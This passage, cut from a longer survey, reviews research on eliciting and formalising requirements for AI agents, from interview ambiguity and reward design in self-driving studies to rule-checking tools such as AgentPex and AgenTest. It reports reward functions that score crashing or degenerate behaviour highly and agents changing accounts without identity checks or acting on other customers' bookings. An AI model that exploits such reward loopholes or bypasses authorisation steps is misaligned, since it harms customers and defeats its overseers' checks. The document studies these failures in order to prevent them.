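| Why nobody mentions it | Example from the refund shop | What might reveal it |
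|---|---|---|
| The person cannot put it into words | An experienced clerk senses that a request is dishonest but can't say how | Watching the clerk and discussing actual cases |
| It seems too obvious | Clerks look up the order before paying | A direct question or a scenario |
| The person prefers to hide it | Clerks split large refunds to avoid asking for approval | The log, or someone with no reason to hide it |
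| Nobody has thought of it | A customer's own AI agent requests 50 refunds in a minute | Unusual scenarios and a wider range of people |

Experts can become less aware of how they do something as they get better at it, which makes the first problem worse. When asked to explain their method, they may give a tidy account that leaves out the cues they actually use.

Analysts have the best chance of uncovering what stakeholders leave unsaid when it was omitted because it seemed obvious, since stakeholders can easily supply it once asked. An art historian in Ferrari and colleagues' study wanted software to help match paintings with artists. He didn't mention that many of the pictures he needed existed only on paper until the analyst asked whether the files were in JPEG or TIFF format, and he replied that there was no digital archive. The analyst had wrongly assumed that the files existed, but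 the question worked because it was specific enough for the historian to correct that assumption.

Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2014) write in *An Exploratory Study of Topic Importance in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* that information may stay hidden when the stakeholder thinks it unimportant and the analyst also doesn't raise it. The analyst controls only what they raise themselves, so it helps to know in advance which topics stakeholders tend not to bring up.

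*What Stakeholders Will or Won't Say* (2014) presents the Elicitation Topic Map, a diagram of topics that stakeholders may or may not raise. The researchers identified the topics partly through interviews with requirements engineers. They then surveyed business people about how likely they would be to bring up each topic unprompted, and evaluated the same question with students, using social networking websites as the example. An analyst can prepare questions on the topics rated unlikely to come up and leave the others to the stakeholder.

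The survey is limited because people may be poor judges of what they would leave out. Reading a topic on a questionnaire reminds them of it, a reminder they don't get in an interview. Recordings of real interviews would be a better test of the map.

Deliberate silence is harder to study. Shaw cites earlier work on planning, which found that some stakeholders would not voice opinions that went against social norms. Most research on interviews is little help here. Shen and colleagues assume that stakeholders are truthful, and the people whom Ferrari and colleagues interviewed had come to describe their own product ideas, so they had little reason to hide anything. The refund clerks do have a reason, so the log is the better source in their case, because it shows the split refunds whatever the clerks say about them.

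Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) conclude in *Requirements Elicitation* that there is no "silver bullet" for finding requirements that nobody has thought of. They rate workshops and prototypes as having limited potential, and suggest open-ended questions, longer observation, and larger and more varied sets of scenarios. These ratings come from a survey of the field, not an experiment that counted discoveries. In one of Ferrari and colleagues' interviews, a customer and the analyst discussed many safety features of a smart lift, but neither mentioned safety certification. More questions about the lift itself might not have helped, but a lift inspector would probably have raised certification at once.

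### Watching experts at work

Shaw describes a visit to a chemical plant that had recently installed a central control room. Staff could now monitor data from the whole plant in one place, but this improved control less than the company had expected.

The reason was that experienced operators had been anticipating problems as they walked through the plant, by noticing a new smell, a change in a sound or a whiff of oil. Once they were sitting in the control room, they lost these signals, which the instruments did not supply. When Shaw visited, the company was looking for a way to keep the advantages of the control room without losing what the operators had learned from walking around.

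An analyst who asked the operators what information they needed might well have been given a list of instrument readings. By following an operator on a round, the analyst could have seen them stop, sniff and turn towards a pump, and asked why. The story is one visitor's recollection and doesn't compare observation with interviews, but it shows how a design can remove the source of a skill that nobody has written down. A log of instrument readings would leave out smells, as the control room did, so an AI agent trained on it could not learn how the operators used smell.

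Carrizo, Dieste and Juristo cite a proposal that analysts should behave like apprentices. Stakeholders know their job well but aren't necessarily good at teaching it, so analysts learn by watching and taking part. This can reveal details and work strategies that people struggle to describe in an interview.

Observation has drawbacks too. *Knowns and Unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023) mentions expense as a frequent complaint. What the analyst finds also depends on how long they watch and under what circumstances. If no closed card comes up during a week of observation, the analyst learns nothing about how clerks handle them. An analyst who sees a clerk split a refund still has to ask whether the shop approves.

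### Misunderstandings as clues

Ferrari and colleagues argue that ambiguity can be useful in an interview, since a confusing remark often means the stakeholder is relying on something the analyst doesn't know. Analysts usually regard ambiguity as a defect, though, because it leads to bad requirements.

In 34 unstructured interviews, seven software engineers and eleven experts in fields such as medicine, agronomy and art history described software they would like built. The first author acted as the analyst every time and noted whatever he found ambiguous. The notes and recordings yielded 232 ambiguous remarks.

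The researchers describe understanding as a process with two stages. Let k be what the customer means. The analyst first has to find some meaning in the words, and then that meaning has to fit what the analyst already believes about the system and its surroundings:

k gets through = k is interpretable ∧ k is acceptable,

where ∧ means "and". An ambiguity arises if either stage fails, or if the analyst can read the remark as some other meaning k′. (The researchers set aside cases in which the analyst rejects k′ straight away, as people do when they hear that someone went to the bank to open an account and never think of a river.)

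The first stage failed when a customer designing an app to show walls in different colours said that it should work "taking light into account". The analyst could not tell what this meant. The customer turned out to want the app to preserve the shading on the wall.

The second stage failed when a customer asked when the next bus would arrive, then asked for its position too. The analyst understood the words but not the purpose of the request. The customer explained that a traffic delay would be a reason to travel another way, possibly from a different street. This goal had not come up before, and it affects the design because a map alone might not show whether traffic caused the delay.

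Sometimes the analyst finds two acceptable meanings for a customer's word. One customer wanted members of parliament to see what was going on in specific "areas", which could have meant regions or subjects. The analyst asked, and the customer meant regions.

A misunderstanding is dangerous when the wrong meaning seems to fit. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing said that the movement should change, because her daughter liked novelty. The analyst assumed that she meant the speed and moved on. Much later, the mother mentioned a sequence of three movements in one direction and two in another, which showed that she had meant the direction. If she had not mentioned it, the wrong requirement would have gone into the specification unnoticed.

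Ferrari and colleagues then judged what each ambiguity had helped to reveal.

| What came to light | Interviews with software engineers | Interviews with domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated requirement | 59% | 15% |
| An unstated fact about the field | 12% | 61% |
| An unstated goal | 4% | 8% |
| Something neither person had considered | 16% | 12% |
| Nothing of this kind | 9% | 4% |

In both groups, over 90% of the ambiguities led to something new. Software engineers mostly left out what they wanted, while experts in other fields mostly left out how their field works. Developers of an agent for a hospital or a shop usually have to deal with the second kind of omission.

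These percentages need some caution, as the researchers say. They developed the categories from the same interviews and did the judging themselves. They also define tacit knowledge broadly, as anything relevant that the customer had in mind but did not express properly, so an answer to almost any sensible request for clarification would qualify. The figures cover only the ambiguities that the analyst noticed. They can't show how much stayed hidden, or whether a good list of prepared questions would have revealed as much.

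Later work suggests that analysts miss many ambiguities. In *Interview Review*, Ferrari reports an exploratory study in which two people listened to recordings of interviews. They found an ambiguity that the analyst had not detected in 46% of cases, and the analyst and the listeners agreed in only 26%.

In *Interview Review*, Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) followed this with an experiment involving 42 students. The analyst and a second person each reviewed the recording after the interview. Of all the ambiguities found, 32% were found during the interview and 68% in the review. The two reviewers tended to find different ambiguities, so a second listener can catch some that the analyst misses. Experienced analysts might catch more during the interview than students do. A review only produces further questions, which someone has to take back to the stakeholder.

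### What answers can supply that records cannot

Despite these gaps, interviews are useful because stakeholders can state what should happen in a situation that has never arisen, as the manager did with the fraud rule. The advantage of relying on behaviour is that it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

Stakeholders can also explain why they want a rule. Combining the log with the interview did not remove the false rule about splitting refunds. Suppose the manager adds that she wants a second person to check whenever the shop might lose a large sum on one order. The developers can then see that the rule about splitting refunds is false and that the limit should apply to the total for the order rather than to each payment.

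Elicitation can also include people who do not appear in the log. A record of refunds omits customers who gave up because the refund form was too confusing, so the analyst has to look for them. An agent could serve these customers better if its developers knew what had gone wrong.

In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, Breaux and Singhal (2026) doubt that a language model can replace stakeholder interviews, because needs that nobody has spoken or written down are unlikely to appear in its training data. They expect models to answer questions about such needs poorly, and fluent wording may lead readers to trust the answers anyway.

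This argument is strongest for knowledge specific to one organisation. One manager may find it too obvious to mention that the agent should look up the order first, but thousands of other shops may have put that step in their manuals, so a model could easily suggest it. The model has no comparable source for what a particular clerk notices about a dishonest customer, or for how much inconvenience this shop will accept to prevent fraud.

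The answers can still be wrong. A mechanical engineer in Ferrari and colleagues' study said that a regulation required him to ask every seller of a component for an offer. The analyst thought this was impossible in practice, asked about it, and learned that the regulation was changing and the engineer did not know what it said. If the analyst had not asked, the engineer's statement could have become a false rule. The remedy was to find the regulation or someone who knew it.

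People may also be undecided about what they want. A doctor in the same study asked for software to help general practitioners identify diseases with skin symptoms, and agreed with the analyst that the goal was to reduce unnecessary visits to dermatologists. Later he complained that general practitioners often prescribed an antihistamine when the patient needed an antibiotic. The analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. The doctor hesitated for ten seconds, then said the main objective was to help general practitioners recognise whether a condition could be severe. A system built for the first goal could have counted every avoided visit as a success, even when the patient was seriously ill.

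## Turning stated requirements into rules and rewards

Even if the shop's manager tells the developers everything she wants, they still have to write it in a form that a machine can use, and they can distort or omit some of her wishes in the process. The typical mistakes depend on whether they write a reward function, logical formulas or plain text.

### The crash rate hidden in a reward function

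Most people want a self-driving car to reach its destination without hitting anything. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how researchers had turned such wishes into numerical rewards. They reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn the most reward, and studied ten in detail.

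For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a trip that ends in a crash halfway and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total. (One of the seven was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

The other two reward functions ranked the outcomes correctly, so Knox and colleagues calculated how often the car could crash before parking scored higher than driving. One of the two was for a car turning at an intersection. The car gains 1 point for completing the turn, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 for every 0.2-second step.

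| Trip | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the turn in 4 seconds | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Crashes after 2 seconds | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked until the 20-second limit | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |

Let p be the share of trips that succeed, and suppose the rest end in a crash. Driving and parking score the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.835. That is about five completed turns for every crash. Since each turn is about 20 metres long, a car that crashed once every 110 metres would score as well as one that never moved, and a slightly safer car would score better.

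No stakeholder would have agreed to one crash in six trips. But a penalty of 10 looks severe next to a reward of 1, and the problem only becomes clear when someone adds up the rewards and penalties over whole trips. By the same arithmetic, the penalty would have to be about 180,000 to make parking better for any car that crashes more than once in 100,000 completed turns.

The time limit matters too. The same project allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the car's view was blocked. If a turn still took 4 seconds, parking would now lose the car 3 points, and driving would be the better choice for any car that completed at least two turns per crash. The longer limit looks like a technical setting, but it would have roughly doubled the crash rate at which driving still scores better than parking.

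Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

One defence of small penalties is that a car that still drives badly would learn never to move if the penalty were large. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a better driver, or begin training with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value. Either way, the final reward function would reflect the risk people actually accept.

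The researchers failed to capture other wishes because they rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving. At least 13 of the 19 publications did this, for example by penalising lane changes. Such a penalty discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential shaping can provide hints about good behaviour without changing which policy is best. Knox and colleagues closely studied eight publications that used such hints, and none discussed such a guarantee.

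Even a reward that measures the goal directly can score a worse behaviour as highly as a better one. Suppose a self-driving taxi earns reward in proportion to how much of each route it completes. A taxi that always drops its passenger halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

Eight of the publications describe how the researchers designed their reward functions, and in all eight they used trial and error. They wrote a reward function, trained a car with it, watched the car drive and adjusted the numbers until they were satisfied. This catches obvious faults, but it also fits the numbers to the particular program and situations the researchers watched.

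### Tuning a reward to one learning algorithm

Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this process in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a task with a clear requirement. A simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

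The designer chooses a reward for each combination of the creature being hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the creature is not hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the requirement exactly, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it.

Thirty people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for a simple task involving food and water. Nearly all of them added rewards for something other than the goal. When the food and water were close together, 83% of the submitted reward functions led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the food and water were far apart.

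The main cause was that people judged how good each situation was, while the algorithm maximises total reward over time. One participant set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The ranking is plausible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the creature happens not to get thirsty on the way. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 while walking, earns about 10 while eating until it becomes thirsty, and loses 9 on the way back, for a total of about 3.7 over 28 steps. Staying at the water for 28 steps earns 8.4, if constant drinking keeps thirst away.

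The refund shop could make the same mistake. The manager would rightly say that a case is closer to being resolved once someone has looked up the order. But if the developers gave the agent a point for every lookup, it could earn more points by looking up the same order all day than by paying refunds.

Booth and colleagues also examined overfitting, where a reward function works well with one learning algorithm or setting and badly with others. In a separate computer experiment, they trained creatures with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the creatures did. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking almost unrelated to the first, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

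The researchers tested every participant's reward functions with three standard algorithms to look for overfitting. They considered 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least when food and water were close. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. One person's discarded function scored 138,092, while their submitted function scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

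This test finds overfitting rather easily, because a single win by any discarded function with any of the three algorithms is enough. Overfitting still matters in practice, because a team that changes its learning algorithm may keep the old reward function on the assumption that it describes the task, when it is partly fitted to the old algorithm. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for the proposal in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) to treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and not as a complete statement of it.

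### Newer work on writing rewards

A form that looks simpler than a reward function can be harder to write correctly. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) asked 15 people, most of whom had never taken an AI course, to watch videos of a robot or a self-driving car and specify the behaviour they saw, once as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and once as a table of rewards. About 47% of the reward tables were correct, but only 18% of the goals.

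When writing goals, people often listed facts that were true only partway through the task. Some included "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible to reach. They were trying to describe a procedure, but a goal describes only the end result. In two follow-up studies, people did about equally well with goals and rewards. Most participants in the main study nevertheless found goals easier, so how easy people find a format is a poor guide to whether they are using it correctly. The tasks were small, and participants were describing a video instead of their own wishes.

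Developers can also check a reward function against a stakeholder's judgements before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this. A stakeholder ranks several outcomes, and a program ranks the same outcomes by their total reward. If there are no ties,

score = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

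In their driving example, a safe trip earns 10, parking earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above parking. A stakeholder would probably rank parking higher. The two rankings would then agree on five of the six pairs that the four outcomes form, giving a score of (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Because every pair counts equally, the score does not show that the one disagreement concerns a 10% risk of a crash, so developers need to look at the pairs as well.

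Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry creature. The practitioners picked the one that led to better behaviour 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. The rankings came from the task's own measure of success instead of an expert, so the experiment did not include the errors and hesitations of a real stakeholder.

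Language models can now write reward functions and revise them based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares such methods under equal conditions.

This 2026 benchmark covers six methods and 30 design choices, only four of which clearly helped. On humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the researchers watched the resulting behaviour and judged all 9 unnatural.

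The researchers then showed that the reward was partly to blame, along with the learning process. They scripted robots that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. The benchmark's designers wanted a robot to walk, but they rewarded something a robot can do without walking. There were only two raters, and both had a stake in the work, though hardly anyone would call hopping while facing backwards a normal walk.

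### Formulas that mean more than their writer intended

Logical rules avoid some of these problems, as in the example of the robot and the lava, but their operators have exact meanings that can differ from those of similar English words.

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied how people misunderstand linear temporal logic, the notation that uses □ and ◇. People made many more errors when translating English into formulas than on the other kinds of question. This is the skill they need most, since they have to write a correct formula before they can use it.

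One misreading concerns the operator U, or "until". The formula

held U approved

means that a refund stays on hold until the manager approves it, *and* that she does eventually approve it. People who misread U take it to be "weak until", which leaves out the second condition.

| What happens to the refund | What U means | How people misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on hold, then gets approval | Satisfied | Satisfied |
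| Stays on hold forever because the manager refuses | Violated | Satisfied |
| Goes out before approval | Violated | Violated |

The manager might say "hold large refunds until I approve them", but she surely also wants to be able to refuse them. If a developer translates her sentence word for word into a formula, a monitor will raise a false alarm whenever she refuses a refund. Asking her to check the formula will help only if she can read it.

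A correct formula can hide the same misunderstanding. Someone who writes (held U approved) ∧ ◇approved adds a condition that U already contains, which suggests they think U is weak. The formula works, but the same person may get the next one wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* reports some evidence of such misconceptions from spot checks rather than a systematic count. Some participants were used to software that checks what formulas mean and might have made fewer errors with it.

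A missing symbol can do as much damage. The rule □(invoice → ◇paid) covers every invoice, but without the □ it covers only an invoice present at the first moment of the trace, so a monitor would not check later ones.

### Rules taken only from the instructions

Most developers of AI agents write their requirements in plain text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any user messages. The agent can run without anyone translating these requirements into numbers or symbols, but to check whether it follows them, someone has to break the text into separate rules.

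Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present a tool called AgentPex that does this with a language model. The model reads the system prompt and the descriptions of the agent's tools, and extracts rules of several kinds:

- what the agent may say, such as a ban on subjective comments
- the order of its steps
- pairs of steps that must not follow each other
- what information each tool accepts

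The model may extract only rules that the text directly states. If it finds none of a given kind, it returns an empty list. For an airline's agent, the model extracted 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order of steps. Language models then compare each trace with the rules and score the trace from 0 to 100.

In one trace, a customer suspected she had booked some flights by mistake, and the agent correctly cancelled two of them. The task's benchmark gave the agent full marks, but AgentPex gave it 85, partly because the agent had said the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke the ban on subjective comments.

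Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 customer-service traces from three older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect result in 58 traces but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. Much of this is probably due to a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which Claude broke in 128 of its 140 traces. Other violations were more serious, such as the seven times o4-mini changed an account without checking the customer's identity.

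The researchers checked small samples by hand. All 13 violations they reviewed were real, and nine of the ten extracted rules they checked fully matched the instructions. The tenth had lost a condition, which can make a correct rule wrong. If "get approval above $200" became "get approval", the monitor would flag every small refund a clerk paid without approval.

The main risk of extracting only stated rules is missing the ones nobody stated. If the refund agent's instructions came from the manager's interview, AgentPex could extract the approval rule and the fraud rule, but it would have no basis for a rule about the lookup or the phone call.

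AgentPex departs from its own restriction by also having a language model predict the steps a task should require, and it lowers the score if the agent does something else. In the airline example, the predicted plan included fetching the bookings again after the cancellations. Fetching them again may be good practice, but scoring an agent against a predicted plan can also penalise it for doing the job in another acceptable way.

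### Rules added from a model's general knowledge

*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to find the unstated rules as well. In its opening example, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's booking. The agent adds it and charges Bob's credit card. The instructions tell the agent to identify the user but do not state that the user must own the booking.

AgenTest takes rules from the system prompt and the tool descriptions, then prompts a language model to propose other rules that a business of this kind would expect. These cover, for example, whether the customer owns the item, whether its current status allows the action, and which checks should come first. AgenTest discards any proposed rule that depends on something missing from the agent's data, tools or instructions.

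The model also looks for actions that are acceptable individually but together exceed a limit, such as several compensation payments for the same incident. For the refund shop, it might propose applying the $200 limit to the total refunded on an order, which would catch the split refunds.

AgenTest next divides each rule into cases that it can test. Each case has a "given" (the circumstances), a "when" (the request) and a "then" (what the agent must or must not do). Suppose an airline allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds:

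C = C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ C₃ ∨ C₄,

where ∨ means "or". The agent must refuse only if all four fail:

¬C = ¬C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ ∧ ¬C₃ ∧ ¬C₄,

where ¬ means "not". A tester who checked only that the customer had booked more than 24 hours ago might wrongly expect a refusal, because the customer could still qualify through insurance.

AgenTest produced 551 of these specific rules for airline, retail and telecoms agents. Two of the researchers judged 88.0% of them correct, with a third settling disagreements.

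| Source of the rule | Rules | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | 68 | 100% |
| System prompt | 261 | 91.2% |
| Model's general knowledge | 222 | 80.6% |

These shares imply that about 43 of the 66 incorrect rules came from the model's general knowledge. Across all sources, 30 of the incorrect rules had no support, such as one that refused post-office-box addresses. Another 19 contradicted the agent's documents, and 17 had dropped a condition, such as one that let the agent compensate a gold member who had not complained about a delayed or cancelled flight.

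AgenTest then created situations in which the rules applied and had a simulated customer talk to the agent. It found human-confirmed violations of 89 rules by agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and of 121 by agents running on Qwen-3.8-Flash. Three other testing methods together found 26 and 49, respectively. Of AgenTest's violations, 45 for DeepSeek and 44 for Qwen concerned rules that appeared nowhere in the agent's instructions or tool descriptions. These included nearly all the cases in which an agent acted on another customer's property.

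When the simulated customer made each request straightforwardly, the DeepSeek agents broke only 6 rules. The other violations occurred when the customer, for example, stated a false premise or held back a detail until the agent asked for it.

AgenTest reduces the number of missing rules but risks adding false ones. The researchers judged correctness without asking an airline or a shop what it wanted, and a rule that most businesses share may not suit a particular one. For example, a shop might be happy to deliver to a post-office box. The proposed rules would make a good list of questions for the manager.

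### Principles written from public input

A company whose model serves millions of people can't get its requirements by interviewing one manager. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public in 2023 to help write principles for a language model.

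They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, combined similar ones and kept those with broad support across the opinion groups that Polis had identified. They then rewrote "The AI should…" statements as "Choose the response that…" instructions, because the training method has a model compare two answers.

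Both steps changed what the participants had said. Selecting for agreement leaves out wishes that matter greatly to a minority. Rewriting a requirement as a comparison weakens it, because a model that must choose the less harmful of two answers has to pick one even when both are unacceptable.

The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. They placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The researchers trained one model on each set. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability, but comparing two models cannot show which principles reduced the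 bias.

The exercise had a small direct effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from the exercise. The company still decided which of the public's principles to adopt.

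## Language models as interviewers

Voting on short statements lets a company hear from a thousand people, but nobody asks them what they meant or what they left out. A language model could interview each of them separately. It could also interview a single shop manager when the developers have no experience of running interviews.

### From a conversation to decisions

The interviewing model's prompt contains a description of what it has to find out, the conversation so far and an instruction to write the next question. After each answer, a program adds the new exchange to the conversation and runs the model again. When time runs out or the model signals that it has finished, the program puts the transcript in the prompt of the model that has to act on it. For the refund agent, that prompt might contain the manager's interview followed by a new case, such as a customer with a closed card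 who wants $300 back.

The transcript then serves as the specification. Nobody has to turn the manager's answers into rules or rewards, but the manager has no short list of rules to check.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, state the aim as a trade-off. The best way of asking questions is the one that minimises the average, over the people it might serve, of

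a·C(s) + b·D(f, f̂(s)).

Here s is the transcript, and C(s) is the person's effort, measured for example in words typed. The function f gives the person's own decision in each case, and f̂(s) gives the decision the model predicts from the transcript. D is the average difference between the two, and the weights a and b express how much effort and disagreement matter.

Suppose the refund agent disagrees with the manager in 5% of cases after a ten-minute interview, and in 12% after she spends three minutes writing a paragraph instead. If a minute of her time counts as much as one percentage point of disagreement, the totals are 10 + 5 = 15 and 3 + 12 = 15, so the methods are equally good. If each percentage point counts double, the totals are 20 and 27, and the interview is better. Disagreement matters more when the agent handles more refunds, so an agent that will handle thousands justifies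 a longer interview than one that will handle ten.

### Five minutes with GPT-4

Li and colleagues gave each of their 388 participants up to five minutes and compared how well a model could then predict their decisions, rather than optimising this formula directly. The three tasks were choosing online articles to read, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which strings of text look like email addresses. People differ on all three, so a model can't rely on general knowledge alone.

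Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others answered questions from GPT-4, which either made up cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended ones. For the articles, two more groups labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 used the paragraph or transcript to estimate the probability that the person would answer yes to each. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person answered yes and 0.2 if they answered no.

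The interviews led to better final predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings, and did better in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on every task, although Li and colleagues had too few participants to establish this for the bread task. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

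In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted user@domain.edu. The rule contradicted the participant's own judgement, and a single question about a .edu address would probably have exposed this. On this task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with participants' paragraphs than with no information about the person, though this could be chance. Asking about made-up cases was the only style of questioning that gave a statistically significant improvement over no information.

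People also overestimated how fully they had covered their preferences in writing. For preferences about articles, they rated their coverage on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards.

### Interviews about whole systems

Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, directly counted the needs an interviewer found, which agreement with a person's decisions doesn't show. Their chatbot, built on GPT-4o, interviewed 33 people, mostly computer science students, who played clients wanting software for a hair salon or a ski resort. Each participant had read a description of their role. The researchers had derived 8 requirements from the salon description and 12 from the resort description.

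The chatbot used either a three-sentence prompt, which told it to "bombard the stakeholder with questions", or a long prompt with a five-step interviewing procedure. With the short prompt, it fully elicited 60.9% of the requirements and partly elicited another 12.8%. With the long prompt, it never elicited two of the salon's requirements, but the overall difference between the prompts was not significant. Raters found about as many common interviewing mistakes in the chatbot's interviews as in earlier interviews by trained students.

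The people in this experiment were real, but they had just read their needs in a written brief. The test therefore shows whether the chatbot raises the right topics, but not whether it would uncover tacit knowledge. The chatbot also ended the interview quickly when participants seemed bored or short of time, sometimes without giving a summary or asking who else to consult.

Shen and colleagues evaluated single questions rather than whole interviews. They took transcripts of 14 real interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics, and had GPT-4o write follow-up questions based on the preceding conversation. Online raters' scores for relevance, clarity and informativeness did not differ significantly between GPT-4o's questions and the human interviewers' questions.

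In a second experiment, GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote questions meant to avoid a named mistake, such as leaving a stakeholder's assumption unexamined. Raters thought GPT-4o avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs. But nobody asked the people in the transcripts the generated questions, so the study can't show that the questions raters preferred would uncover more unstated needs.

### Simulated stakeholders

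Testing interviewers on people is slow, and people vary, so *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play the stakeholder. Each of its 101 scenarios is about a website someone wants built. For each site, annotators wrote a full specification and then a vaguer opening request, such as for a site to search for stocks and generate reports. The 632 details missing from the requests are the unstated needs.

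The simulated stakeholder has a list of needs and reveals each one only when a question touches on it. If a question touches on none of them, the stakeholder replies that it doesn't care. The interviewer can ask up to 20 questions, one at a time.

Seven models from 2025 and early 2026 did poorly. DeepSeek V3.2 recovered 32% of the unstated needs, GPT-5.2 recovered 13% and Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 8%. Stopping early explains part of this. Claude asked about six questions on average, roughly as many as there were needs to find. But GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 questions and still missed most needs. Letting the models reason before each question made most of them stop sooner, and the share DeepSeek recovered fell to 19%. No model recovered more than about 1% of the needs about visual style.

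To check the simulated stakeholder, the researchers replayed 33 interviews with people and compared whether the simulation and the person revealed a need at each point. Agreement was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weaker support for the simulation's realism than it appears. The interviews covered the same salon and ski resort as those of Korn and colleagues, in the same numbers, so the interviewees were probably the same students working from a brief. The simulated stakeholder was also told whether each question was relevant, which made it easier to match the interviewees.

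The same group then built a better interviewer, OntoAgent, described in *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026). OntoAgent chooses its questions from a checklist arranged as a tree. The three main branches are interaction, content and style. Each divides into functions such as search, and each function into details to ask about, such as sorting rules. Experts supply the main branches, and a language model fills in the rest from descriptions of other websites.

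OntoAgent first ranks the branches by their relevance to the opening request. Before each question, it reranks the remaining details based on the conversation, picks one and has the model phrase a question about it. If the stakeholder doesn't want a login, OntoAgent drops every question about logins. After several unproductive questions on a main branch, it asks whether the stakeholder has any other needs of that kind, and drops the branch if not.

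The table shows the share of the simulated stakeholders' unstated needs that each of four interviewers recovered. The third used prompts based on Shen and colleagues' list of mistakes.

| Interviewer | Interaction | Content | Style | All needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with a basic prompt | 19% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| LLMREI's short prompt | 59% | 51% | 9% | 39% |
| Prompt based on common mistakes | 70% | 65% | 17% | 52% |
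| OntoAgent | 74% | 64% | 55% | 69% |

A three-sentence prompt did three times as well as the basic one, which suggests that the low scores in ReqElicitGym reflect the researchers' prompts as much as the models' abilities. Most of OntoAgent's gain came from the tree. Adding it to GPT-5.1, without ranking or dropping any branches, raised the share from 13% to 41%. When six other models replaced GPT-5.1, OntoAgent still recovered between 55% and 68%.

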